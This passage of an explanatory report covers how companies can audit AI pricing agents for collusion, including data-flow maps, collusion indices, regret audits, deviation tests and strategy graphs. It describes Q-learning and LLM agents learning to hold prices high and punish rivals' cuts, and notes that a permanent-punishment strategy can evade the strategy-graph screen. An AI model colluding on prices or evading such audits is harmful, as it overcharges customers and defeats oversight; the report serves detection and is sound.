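| Spoofing (US futures markets) | Intent to cancel when placing the order | Why the agent places orders that it later cancels, and what its supervisors knew |
| Misleading orders (EU) | A false or misleading signal, or an artificial price | How the orders changed what other traders saw, and whether they had a legitimate purpose |
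| Disparate treatment | A protected characteristic as a reason for the decision | Whether the agent relies on the characteristic or a stand-in for it |
| Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination in the EU | A disadvantage to a protected group without sufficient justification | Results for each group, the rule that causes any gap, and whether a fairer rule would work |

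## What can prices, profits and data flows reveal about a pricing agent?

A company can learn a good deal about its pricing agent from records, without testing the agent or looking inside the model. Contracts and data logs show whether the agent shares a tool with competitors. Prices and profits can show that customers pay more than they would under competition, but only if the company knows what prices and profits competition would have produced, which it rarely does. A newer method, the regret audit, avoids this problem by checking whether the agent could have made more profit at a different price.

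### Mapping the data

The easiest check is to map what data enter the agent and where its outputs go. In his May 2026 speech, Glad told company lawyers to know this for every pricing and procurement tool, to identify the tools that pool competitors' non-public data, and to document why the pooling is or is not lawful. In November 2024, the Justice Department added questions about AI and pricing software to its guidance on judging corporate compliance programmes. Glad suspects that some companies review their AI tools for privacy, cybersecurity and bias but never consider whether a tool helps them coordinate with competitors.

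If the umbrella shop rents its agent, the map of data flows might fit on one page. The agent receives the shop's costs, sales and stock levels, the rival's public price, and a "local demand score" from the vendor. It sets a price, and a copy of the day's sales goes back to the vendor. The shop should ask how the vendor calculates the demand score, which may draw on the rival's sales, and what happens to the copy, which may help to set the rival's price. It should ask both questions about training as well as daily use. The shop can check part of the answer itself by reading the log of what its systems send.

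The vendor's manuals and sales material belong in the review too. In June 2026, drivers in California sued BP, Marathon, Walmart and other petrol retailers over Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing program. According to Rico (2026), in *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*, the complaint alleges that stations handed over sensitive data on costs and volumes, and that Kalibrate warned them that undercutting competitors would set off a "downward spiral". It also alleges that a "restoration" tool helped nearly all the stations in an area raise prices together. The drivers are relying on California's new law on pricing algorithms, as Stempel reported in *BP, Marathon, 7-Eleven, Walmart sued for allegedly using AI*. If the allegations are accurate, a retailer could have discovered the problem by reading about the product it had bought.

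A data map can reveal a shared hub, but not an agent that learned to collude on its own, because such an agent needs only the data that an agent that doesn't collude would use. Each of the original umbrella agents read only a public price and its own shop's profit, so its data map would show nothing suspicious.

### How far above the competitive price?

If the data are clean, the company can check the prices next. Calvano and colleagues simulated a market where they could calculate exactly what competition and monopoly would produce, then measured where learning agents ended up between the two. Two firms sell similar products that cost them 1 per unit, and customers who find both too expensive buy neither. Each firm has a Q-learning agent that chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The agents remember only the previous round's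 prices, and they play each other until neither has changed its policy for 100,000 consecutive rounds.

Calvano and colleagues report the outcome on a scale that works as a collusion index:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the firms earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist that owned both. The same formula works for prices, but can give quite a different number. In this market, the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Suppose both agents settle on 1.775. The index based on prices is (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), or about 0.67. Calculating it from profits requires knowing how much each firm sells. Per potential customer, each firm earns 0.223 at the competitive price, 0.322 at 1.775 and 0.337 at the monopoly price, which gives an index of about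 0.865. The profit figure is higher because, close to the monopoly price, raising the price further loses almost as much profit through lower sales as it gains through higher margins. Two agents can therefore earn most of a monopoly's profit while their prices are still well below the monopoly level.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, with 1,000 sessions of each. The average profit index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, and was 0.85 for the combination they studied most closely. Three or four sellers colluded less than two did, but still substantially. When the agents gave little weight to future profit, and so had little reason to fear a price war, the index fell as low as 0.16, and the gaps between the 15 allowed prices could account for about 0.12 of that. This suggests that the agents could compete when collusion didn't pay. In a separate experiment,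 the economists forced one agent to cut its price, and the other retaliated.

A manager who looked for two sellers charging the same price would have missed most of these cases. Both agents settled on one common price in only 28% of the closely studied sessions. In another 37%, each agent kept to a constant price but the two prices differed, and in the rest the prices cycled. A review in the first month could also find little wrong with an agent that later learns to collude. With typical settings, the agents took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or roughly 19 months for an agent that reprices every minute, though their prices began to rise much earlier.

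A real company could not calculate the index with any confidence, because it can't see its rival's costs and can only guess how many customers each firm would have at other prices. Small errors in these quantities can change the conclusion. For example, if the accounts had left out delivery and returns, and both firms' true cost in the simulated market were 1.35 instead of 1, then 1.775 would be the competitive price and the index would be 0.

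High margins also have innocent causes. Demand may have risen, wholesale costs may have fallen, or the agent may be better than the old manager at telling which customers will pay more. The agent may also have learned poorly. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which simulated firms kept prices above the competitive level even though they had no memory of what their rivals had done and so could not have punished a price cut. A price war doesn't prove that the agents were colluding before it began, because a fall in costs or demand can produce the same pattern, as Calvano and colleagues point out in their *Science* article.

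### What outsiders found at German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where a government database lets anyone track individual stations' petrol prices. Pricing software that learns became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) measured what happened to the stations' margins, the gap between the pump price and the cost of the fuel.

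The economists did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from pricing data. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked four aspects of each station's pricing: how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to changes in the oil price and to the local weather. For each one, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations did, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

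Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local market is changing. The economists therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had the software as a proxy for support from the brand's headquarters. Headquarters' decisions affect whether a station adopts the software but presumably have little to do with its local market. Using this method, the economists estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

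The economists found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely predicted demand better, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. After all the stations in a market had adopted it, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Calvano and colleagues list this asymmetry among the signs of collusion, since competing firms have no reason to respond more strongly to cuts than to increases.

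The study doesn't prove that the software colluded. The economists inferred which stations used it, and they couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product. Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. But the pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting or lower costs, which would have helped isolated stations too.

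Finding this effect took outside economists with data on a whole country. A single station's manager would have seen margins rise after the purchase, as the vendors promised, and would have had no reason to suspect anything. A chain with many branches can run much of the same comparison itself, because it knows when each branch installed the agent and which branches have competitors nearby. If margins rose only at branches with nearby competitors, and rose most where those competitors also appear to use pricing software, the chain has reason to look further.

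### Did the agent pass up profit?

A company with one shop can't make that comparison, but it can check whether its agent's prices were the most profitable ones available. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, designed an audit based on this idea. A competing seller charges whatever earns it the most given its rivals' prices, but a colluding seller passes up price cuts that would earn it more that day, so its own records can show a series of missed opportunities. The audit measures these by the seller's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by replacing its prices with better ones if its rivals' prices had stayed the same.

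Regret is easy to calculate if you know what the shop would have sold at every price. When both umbrella shops charge $10, each makes $180 a day. At $8, the first shop would have made $200, so its regret is $20 a day. But an agent that always charges $10 generates no data on what happens at $8. The audit therefore requires the agent to vary its price at random occasionally, and to log in every round the probability of choosing each price, the price it charged, and the quantity it sold.

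Hartline and colleagues show how to add this to an existing agent. Suppose the shop lets the agent set the price on 85% of days and picks one of the three prices at random on the other 15%. An agent that prefers $10 then charges $10 with 90% probability, and $8 and $6 with 5% probability each. For simplicity, suppose also that the rival's agent does not respond to one-day price cuts and stays at $10.

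The auditor next estimates sales at each price. On a day when the agent charges $8, the auditor divides the 50 umbrellas sold by the 5% probability of that price and records 1,000 for $8. On every other day the auditor records zero for $8. One day in twenty has a record of 1,000, so the average over all days is 50, the correct figure. Dividing by the probability is necessary when the probabilities change from day to day. If the agent charged $10 mostly on rainy days, a plain average would compare rainy-day sales at $10 with dry-day sales at $8. Dividing by each day's probability corrects for that.

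The auditor then takes the days on which the agent charged each price and looks for the replacement that would have earned the most. The umbrellas still cost the shop $4 each, and $8 turns out to be the best price throughout:

| Price charged | Share of days | Umbrellas sold | Profit per day | Gain from charging $8 instead | Share of days × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 90% | 30 | $180 | $20 | $18 |
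| $8 | 5% | 50 | $200 | $0 | $0 |
| $6 | 5% | 70 | $140 | $60 | $3 |

The agent's regret is $21 per day. An agent that usually charged $8 and experimented just as often would have a regret of $4 per day, all from the days when it randomly charged $10 or $6. An auditor can distinguish the two with a regret threshold of $10 per day.

The auditor considers each price separately because an agent's average profit can look good even when it colludes at some prices. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller who can recognize customers unwilling to pay much. The seller charges them 0.30 and colludes with a rival to charge everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned more than this mixture, so comparing the seller's profit with that of the best single price would not reveal the collusion. But the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and the full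 audit detects this.

### How much data the audit needs

Random variation makes the estimates noisy, so Hartline and colleagues add an error margin to the estimated regret. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the threshold. With enough data, a seller whose regret is below the threshold will almost certainly pass, and one whose regret is more than double the threshold will almost certainly fail. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

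T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the acceptable chance of a wrong result, r is the threshold per potential sale, and π is the lowest probability with which the agent tries any price. For the umbrella shop, k is 3, the highest price is $10 and π is 5%. If the shop can sell at most 100 umbrellas a day, a threshold of $10 per day makes r $0.10. With α set at 5%, the formula gives about 467 million rounds, which would take more than a million years if the shop changes its price once a day.

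The number is so large partly because the guarantee holds even if demand changes from day to day in the worst possible way for the audit. The follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), acknowledges that the requirement is high and suggests the audit for online markets with very frequent transactions. A shop that just wants a warning sign can manage with much less data. In a thousand days the umbrella agent would charge $8 about 50 times, and if demand is reasonably stable, average sales on those days would give a fair idea of whether $8 pays better than $10. But that would be an ordinary pricing experiment, without the audit's guarantee.

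Experimenting less often wouldn't solve the problem, because if the agent tried each price half as often, the shop would need nearly four times as many rounds. And if a rival punishes even one-day cuts, each random cut could set off a price war, so the audit would be most expensive in the markets where it is most needed.

The 2025 paper relaxes the original audit's requirement that the agent sometimes charge every possible price, which rules out a shop that always charges $9.99 and never $10.00. For any price the agent never tries, the auditor now makes the worst-case assumption that the shop would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price the agent tried. For $10.00, this adds only a cent per umbrella to the shop's apparent missed profit. If the agent tried no lower price, the auditor assumes the maximum possible sales. Hartline and colleagues call the result pessimistic regret,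 because it is the highest regret consistent with the data.

Large gaps still count against the seller. Suppose a competitive umbrella agent charges only $6 and $8. The auditor would assume it could also have sold 50 umbrellas at $10, for a profit of $300, although the true profit would be $180. The agent would appear to give up $100 each day it charged $8, and would fail the audit unless it sometimes tried $10. Hartline and colleagues deliberately put the burden on the seller to produce enough evidence that it is competing.

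The refinement also helps companies that never logged their agent's probabilities. If the agent changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can estimate those probabilities from how often the agent charged each price over a period.

### Running the audit on one's own agent

Hartline and colleagues designed the audit for regulators, but a company can run it on its own data. It needs only its own prices, sales and costs, not its rivals' data or access to the agent's code. A company that rents its agent can add the random variation itself by occasionally replacing the recommended price, as long as the vendor lets it. The audit also uses data from the market where the agent works. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during official tests than on the road, as a reason not to rely on simulated tests alone.

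The company also has an advantage over a regulator, because it knows its own costs. A regulator usually knows only that the cost lies within some range, and has to pass a seller if any cost in that range would make its prices look competitive. In a 2025 experiment by Hartline and colleagues, two Q-learning agents set prices for a million rounds in each of 100 runs. The agents usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, when competition would have produced at most 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its regret was about 0.012, double the example threshold of 0.006. If the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3, the regret was only 0.003 and the seller passed, but the company would use the true cost and see the problem.

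This advantage shrinks when the company isn't sure what one more sale costs it. A hotel room costs little to clean, for example, but selling it today may mean turning away a guest who would pay more tomorrow. The method also assumes that this cost stays the same, so it doesn't work well for petrol.

A failed audit doesn't prove collusion. An agent that prices poorly also passes up profit, and one that hasn't experimented enough can appear to. The agents in the 2025 simulation kept no memory of their rival's prices, so their high prices came from inaccurate estimates and not from any threat of a price war. A failed audit also doesn't mean that the company has broken the law, since holding back from a price cut for fear of retaliation is mostly lawful without an agreement. But a company would want to know about any of these problems, because it is either losing money or earning it in a way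 it may later have to explain.

Passing this test does not guarantee competitive prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, shows this for a market where one seller uses an agent that is certain to end up with almost no regret, and a second seller then looks for the most profitable way to price against it. Prices end up close to the monopoly level, although neither seller threatens the other.

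A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, customers will pay up to $1, and the cheaper of two sellers gets every sale. The second seller picks a random price between $0 and $1 each day, ignoring what the first seller does. If the first seller's agent charges 50 cents, it is cheaper half the time and earns an average of 25 cents per customer. No other price would earn it more. At 40 cents, for example, it would win 60% of the time and earn 24 cents. The agent therefore learns to charge 50 cents and has no regret. The second seller wins the other half of the sales at an average price of 25 cents, which brings in 12.5 cents per customer. Customers therefore pay 37.5 cents on average, whereas competition would have pushed the price almost to zero.

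The second seller can earn even more by choosing some prices more often than others. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues used a computer to calculate the best fixed pattern and found that customers would then pay about 74% of the monopoly price and the two sellers would earn roughly equal amounts. The first seller would pass a regret audit, and a test for retaliation would detect none by either seller.

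Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit would catch the second seller. In the simplified case, that seller could have charged 49 cents every day and earned 49 cents per customer instead of 12.5, so its regret is large. They also point out that prices can't stay above the competitive level if both sellers have no regret, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree. This answer works for a regulator who can audit everyone in the market, but a company can audit only its own agent. If the umbrella shop's agent passes, the shop knows that its agent is responding sensibly to the rival's prices, but not whether those prices are competitive. To find out, it would need the rival's logs, which it can't safely ask for.

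## How can a company test a pricing agent for collusion?

A company can test how its agent would respond to a price cut by freezing the agent's policy and running it in a simulated market. The company's records can't show this if no such cut ever happened. Most tests of this kind come from researchers who had access to the policies of every seller in the market. A company has only its own, which limits what it can do alone.

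### The deviation test

The standard test comes from Calvano and colleagues. They trained two Q-learning agents in a simulated market until both agents' policies had stopped changing, then forced one agent to cut its price for one round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The other agent followed its learned policy throughout, and the first returned to its own policy in the next round.

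The usual result was a short price war. When both agents had settled at 1.78, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93, and the first agent cut its price, the second lowered its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven rounds. The first agent gained in the round of the cut but lost more in the price war, so its total discounted profit fell by 3 to 4%. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of the 1,000 sessions.

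Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to reward cooperation and punish cheating. They pointed out that after small price cuts, both agents next charged even less than the cut price. This counted against the other explanation they considered, that prices simply return to their resting point after any disturbance. In that case, prices would have risen straight after the cut. The punishments also tended to be harshest in the settings where the agents earned the most.

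### High prices without a working threat

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* that the agents are returning to their usual prices after a disturbance, not punishing each other. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same market, froze the policies and got the same price wars. When one agent cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. Then they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival again lowered its price, from about 1.78 to about 1.51, before both agents returned to their earlier prices. A seller that wanted high prices would seem to have no reason to punish a competitor for charging more.

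The researchers next examined why prices come back after a disturbance. With 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, there are 225 combinations of last prices. Once the two agents stop learning, each combination leads to exactly one next combination, so prices must eventually become fixed or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89%), all 225 combinations led to the same fixed prices or the same cycle. Prices in those pairs would return after any disturbance, so the return isn't evidence that the agents recognized a price cut as cheating. Training did make the return faster and more reliable. Prices came back in 99% of trials with trained pairs, after about 5 rounds on average, compared with 70% of trials and about 14 rounds for pairs with random tables.

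An agent that has learned its own strategy for sustaining high prices should be able to use some of it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore matched agents from different pairs, with learning still off. The collusion index, measured here on prices, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It was about the same, 0.138, when the agents came from pairs that had settled at the same price. The economists also matched agents with a scripted seller that cooperated until the first undercut and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents undercut it and lost the high prices. The agents' table was complex enough to hold a punishment strategy, since the economists wrote two into it by hand and both worked.

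The most damaging result is that in all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could have earned more by changing its strategy. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found, but a real seller that cuts its price need not return to its old policy a round later. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each agent's most profitable plan against its partner's frozen policy, accounting for all of the partner's reactions. On average, that plan earned 17.5% more than the agent was earning. Prices stayed high because the agents had stopped experimenting before they found these more profitable plans.

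These numbers are hard to reconcile with the original study. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions each agent was already responding to the other in the best possible way, and that there was little room to exploit either one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute most of the difference to which deviations each study checked. They read the earlier study as measuring the gain from improving a single step, whereas they allowed the agent to keep deviating. They also trained their agents for a fixed period. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to be conclusive.

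A price war after a forced price cut is now weaker evidence that the agent has learned a punishment strategy. It could equally be the path prices take back to their resting point after any disturbance. Nobody disputes that customers in these markets pay well above the competitive price. They do so whether or not a threat keeps the price high, and a seller that briefly cuts its price still loses money.

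Replacing or resetting one of the agents, as the experiment with strangers might suggest, would probably disrupt collusion only temporarily if the agents kept learning. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their own agents with learning switched on, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20% but then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and Zahn likewise found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that collusion broke down when they moved agents to a new environment but returned with further learning.

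### How much of a response is punishment?

Even a seller that maximizes only today's profit will usually lower its price when its rival does, because otherwise it loses too many customers. A deviation test that counts the whole response as punishment will therefore wrongly flag honest sellers. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, measured the size of this error in a version of the same market. In three of the four conditions where agents could see each other's prices, ordinary profit-seeking explained between a third and a half of the response to a price cut. In the fourth, it predicted a larger response than the one observed.

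Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, built this correction into a broader audit for pricing and trading agents, including those that run on LLMs. The main part of the audit is a paired deviation test. Software copies a running market, including every agent's history and notes and the random numbers still to come. In the copy, one agent is forced to cut its price, and both markets then continue.

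Suppose both agents charge 1.81, and in the copy one of them is forced to cut its price by 10%, to 1.63, for one round. If the other agent charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, the cut caused the difference. The other agent has matched the full cut of 0.18, which counts as a response of 1. A seller that only maximized its current profit would match between 0.29 and 0.44 of the cut, depending on the prices, and so charge between 1.73 and 1.76. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment if it clearly exceeds this baseline and the cut isn't profitable over the following rounds.

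Both copies of the market use the same random numbers so that an LLM's ordinary variation isn't mistaken for a response to the price cut. Tran and Yu tested this by comparing two copies of a market with no forced price cut in either. Models they ran themselves gave identical answers in both copies in 94 to 98% of cases, but a model they reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23 to 45%. A company that rents its model can still run the test, but it needs more repetitions to separate the effect of the cut from chance.

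The other three parts of the audit guard against misreading the result:

- Placebos are agents that cannot be colluding, such as one that trades alone or cares only about the current round. If they reach the same outcome, it doesn't take a threat to produce it.
- Scale sweeps change the units, for example by multiplying all prices and costs by ten. A strategy based on profit should scale with them, while an agent that goes on adding 50 cents to its cost has merely learned a number.
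- Positive controls are agents known to punish. Tran and Yu told one LLM to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a round at the competitive price. It lowered its price by 1.72 times the cut, and the audit detected it.

### Equal profits, different strategies

The audit found that Q-learning pricing agents punished price cuts. When a competitor cut its price, they lowered their own by 1.3 times as much, and the competitor's cut lost money. This finding is based on a price cut that lasted one round, so the objection of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applies to it too.

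Tran and Yu also trained small LLMs to set prices, and what the models learned depended on their opponents in training. A model with 0.6 billion parameters that trained against copies of itself learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive price, regardless of what its rival did. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, it still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73.

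Tran and Yu trained the same model separately against two scripted rivals. One played tit-for-tat, charging whatever the model had charged the round before. The other undercut the monopoly price in about half of all rounds. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged twice their cost in nearly every round and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so no one could have told the pairs apart by comparing their price and profit records.

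Forcing one copy in each pair to cut its price by 10% showed that only the second pair enforced its high prices. In the first pair, where the model had trained against tit-for-tat, the other copy ignored the cut, and the copy that made it earned an extra 39% of a round's competitive profit. The model had learned not to cut prices because its own cuts had always ended up reducing its profit during training. But its rival had never cut first, so it hadn't learned how to respond to a cut. In the second pair, the model had learned to match cuts by training against the cheater. The other copy matched the forced cut in full, and the copy that made it lost 18% of a round's profit.

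The enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs. In the run shown here, a price cut of up to 5% was still profitable, while one of 20% clearly lost money, so a company that tested a single small cut would have missed the enforcement. The enforcement also arose by accident, since Tran and Yu had rewarded the model for making money against a cheater and never for keeping prices high.

A company that can test only its own agent may miss collusion that depends on a rival's agent. Tran and Yu put one of each model in the same market, and both charged twice their cost. The cheater-trained model punished the other's price cuts, while the one trained on tit-for-tat punished nobody. If the umbrella shop owned the second kind of agent, it would pass a test for retaliation, even though a threat from the rival's agent was helping to keep the price high.

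Among the untrained LLMs that set prices from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, while a seller maximizing current profit would match about 0.37 of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. In one of those two, Tran and Yu changed the objective so that only the current round counted. The model then matched only 0.40 of the cut, close to the profit-maximizing response, although it was still reading its own earlier plan to match cuts. They also added a line giving a "reference price" of 1.34 to the instructions of 19 trained models, and 16 of them opened at exactly that price nearly every time. A test result therefore applies only to the instructions that the company used in the test.

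### Mapping the whole policy

A deviation test starts from one set of prices and tries a few cuts. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) instead maps what the sellers would do after every possible combination of last round's prices. Each combination is a point in the strategy graph, with an arrow to the combination that the sellers' frozen policies would produce next.

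The smallest useful example has two sellers and three prices, low (the competitive price), middle and high (the monopoly price), which gives nine points, one for each pair of prices. When both sellers compete, every arrow leads to low/low, and the market stays there. In one collusive strategy, high/high leads back to itself, low/low leads to high/high, and the other seven points lead to low/low. If one seller cuts its price from high, both sellers therefore charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price.

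The two maps look different even without the price labels. In the collusive map, eight points reach the resting place through low/low, counting low/low itself. In the competitive map, no point lies on any route but its own. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call the largest such count the maximum betweenness, so it is 8 in the collusive map and 1 in the competitive one. They also count the arrows that enter the resting place directly (2 in the collusive map and 9 in the competitive one) and calculate the average length of the route back. These measures don't require data on costs, demand or the competitive price, which a company usually lacks.

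To see whether the pattern survives in learned policies, the study trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices each. It varied how much the agents valued future profit, so that some pairs competed and others colluded. The collusion index had a correlation of +0.67 with maximum betweenness, −0.67 with the number of direct arrows, and +0.57 with the length of the route. These are strong relationships for such a crude measurement, but a correlation of 0.67 explains less than half of the variation, and many individual pairs would be misplaced. When agents were matched with strangers, the index fell from 0.65 to 0.14, but maximum betweenness and the number of direct arrows still tracked it about as well.

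The maps don't settle the dispute about punishment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn interpret the bottleneck as a sign of reward and punishment, but a map would look the same if all paths simply led through one point. Their examples also weaken the opposing argument that a price war after a price rise rules out a working threat. In one example, a collusive strategy keeps both sellers at the middle price, and a seller that moves up to the high price also sets off a round of low prices, even though each seller's strategy is the best response to the other's. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this point, and their case depends more on the profitable plans that the agents had missed.

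The method can miss collusion that is enforced by permanent punishment. Suppose two sellers stay at high/high as long as neither moves, but any deviation sends them to low/low forever. Eight of the nine points then lead to low/low, and high/high is connected to none of them. The measures use only the largest connected part of the map, so the market looks perfectly competitive even if the sellers are at high/high, charging monopoly prices. In the nine-point market, 27 of the 28 strategy pairs that Eschenbaum and Meylahn classed as competitive included a threat of this kind. They found that Q-learning agents rarely learn such strategies, but someone who wanted to evade the screen could write one.

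Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose the graph as a screen to help an authority decide where to look, and say that it is not a finding of collusion. They offer no cutoff above which a score becomes suspicious. The graph also grows quickly. Two sellers with 15 prices and a one-round memory need 225 points, but three sellers with 20 prices and a two-round memory need 64 million. A company that has only its own agent's policy cannot draw the graph, because every arrow depends on the policies of all the sellers.

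### Retraining one agent

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, proposed a test that doesn't require a definition of punishment. The company freezes one agent, resets the other to the start of its training, and retrains it against the frozen one. If the two had been colluding, the retrained agent should learn to exploit its rival's policy and earn more. If the rival charges the competitive price, there is nothing to exploit. Courthoud's simulations matched both predictions.

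The 17.5% gain in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is in effect an exact version of this result, calculated rather than found by retraining. Both results depend on the agents colluding imperfectly. If each seller's threat were strong enough that no plan could beat cooperation, retraining would find no improvement and the pair would pass. The regret audit described earlier would still catch such a pair, because it compares prices as if the rival would not react. The retraining test can also fail an innocent agent that has learned badly, because retraining can improve it.

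Courthoud considered the full test infeasible because retraining is expensive and someone would meanwhile have to stop every other seller in the market from changing its policy. The paper therefore offers a version that a single firm can run using only its own log. For each situation and each price, the company looks up the most recent profit and what happened next. From these entries it calculates a new policy, then checks whether that policy differs from the one in use.

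In simulations, this version moved colluding agents towards more competitive prices and left competitive ones alone, but the results were noisier. In the standard market, the new policy didn't earn significantly more, so the evidence came from the change in prices. The log is the weak point because many of its entries can be out of date. An umbrella agent that remembers both shops' last prices faces nine situations and has three prices to choose from, so there are 27 entries. If both shops have charged $10 for months, only one of those entries is recent. The others date from the agent's early experiments, when the rival's agent may have behaved differently.

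### Agents that cannot see their rivals

Removing a rival's price from an agent's inputs prevents the agent from punishing the rival for a price cut, but prices can still end up above the competitive level. Courthoud tested agents that saw only their own last price, and they ended up closer to the monopoly price than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one agent to cut its price, the rival couldn't see the cut and kept its own price unchanged. The agent that had cut then lowered its price further before returning to the old level. Because it lost money in those rounds, it never learned that a longer cut would have been profitable.

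Arslan and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with a preregistered main analysis. When agents couldn't see their rivals' prices, and so couldn't retaliate, those that always faced the same rival reached an average profit index of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for those whose rivals changed. For agents with a constant rival, a moderate price cut would have immediately raised profit from 80% of the starting points, and the rival would not have responded.

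One possible explanation is that two agents that keep meeting learn from the same events. When one tries a high price, the other earns more in that round whatever it charged, so both may overrate the prices they chose. Only about half of the predictions that Arslan and colleagues derived from this idea held up, so the cause remains uncertain. A test for punishment alone would pass these agents, but a check for missed profit, such as the regret audit, would flag most of them.

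### What a company can test alone

The company can run half of a deviation test on its own. The umbrella shop loads its frozen policy, changes yesterday's rival price from $10 to $8, and sees what its agent would charge. Then it sets the rival's price back to $10 and counts how many days the agent's price stays low. It can estimate from its sales data which price would have earned the most on each of those days. If the agent responds to the $8 price by charging $6 for three days, and a higher price would have earned more each day, it is giving up profit in a way that hurts the rival. The shop should also test an increase in the rival's price and cuts of several sizes.

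To find out whether this response would deter a rival, the shop can train a new seller against its frozen agent in a simulated market. This reverses Courthoud's test. Because only the new seller is learning, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy against the frozen agent eventually. If the new seller learns to leave prices high, the shop's agent can hold them there, but if the new seller learns to undercut, the threat is too weak to deter it.

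The shop must guess the rival's costs for this simulation, but it can repeat the simulation with a range of plausible costs. The new seller should be a type that tries every price. In Tran and Yu's experiments, 49 of 50 Q-learning agents discovered that a price war would deter the cheater. None of the LLMs discovered this unaided, because they almost never tried a price that low. The Q-learning agents had about thirty times as much experience as the LLMs.

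The shop still won't know whether the rival's agent is threatening its own. To find out, it needs a stand-in for the rival, and there are three obvious candidates.

A copy of the company's own agent is the easiest test opponent to obtain, and it makes sense if the rival rents the same product. Otherwise it can mislead. Copies of Tran and Yu's tit-for-tat-trained model never punished each other, so a test with copies would have missed the threat that model faced from the cheater-trained one. Copies can also behave differently from how the agent did in training. In two of the nine cheater-trained runs, copies undercut each other until prices fell to cost or below.

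Separately trained versions of the agent make more varied test opponents, but experiments with strangers show that an agent that colludes with its real competitor may look competitive against anyone else. If prices fall against a new opponent, that doesn't prove the agent was colluding before. Arslan and colleagues found that agents used to changing partners also earned less against complete strangers, and their data could not show that agents with a constant partner lost more. A more useful test is to leave learning switched on and see whether prices climb. This shows whether this kind of agent tends to learn collusion, but not whether the deployed one has.

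The third option is to fit a model of the rival to its public prices. If both shops have charged $10 for a year, the data don't show how the rival would respond to $8, so the fitted model's prediction will depend on what its designer assumed. The random price changes of a regret audit can supply the missing data. At the rates in the earlier example, they would give the shop about 100 price cuts in a thousand days, each followed by the rival's next price. When nobody can copy the deployed agent, Tran and Yu suggest comparing deviations across matched markets. A chain could cut prices at some branches and leave them unchanged at similar ones. These experiments cost real money, especially if the rival retaliates.

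| Test | What the company can do with its own agent | What it needs from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation test | Show the agent a price cut and measure its response | The rival's response to the company's own cuts |
| Cloned-market audit | Run everything in a simulated market with stand-ins | The rival's policy, to copy the market as it is |
| Matching with strangers | Train further agents and pair them with its own | The rival's policy, to measure how the current pair behaves |
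| Strategy graph | List the agent's price in each situation | The rival's price in each situation |
| Retraining | Recalculate the policy from its own log, or train a new seller against the agent | A frozen rival to retrain against |

### What a result would justify

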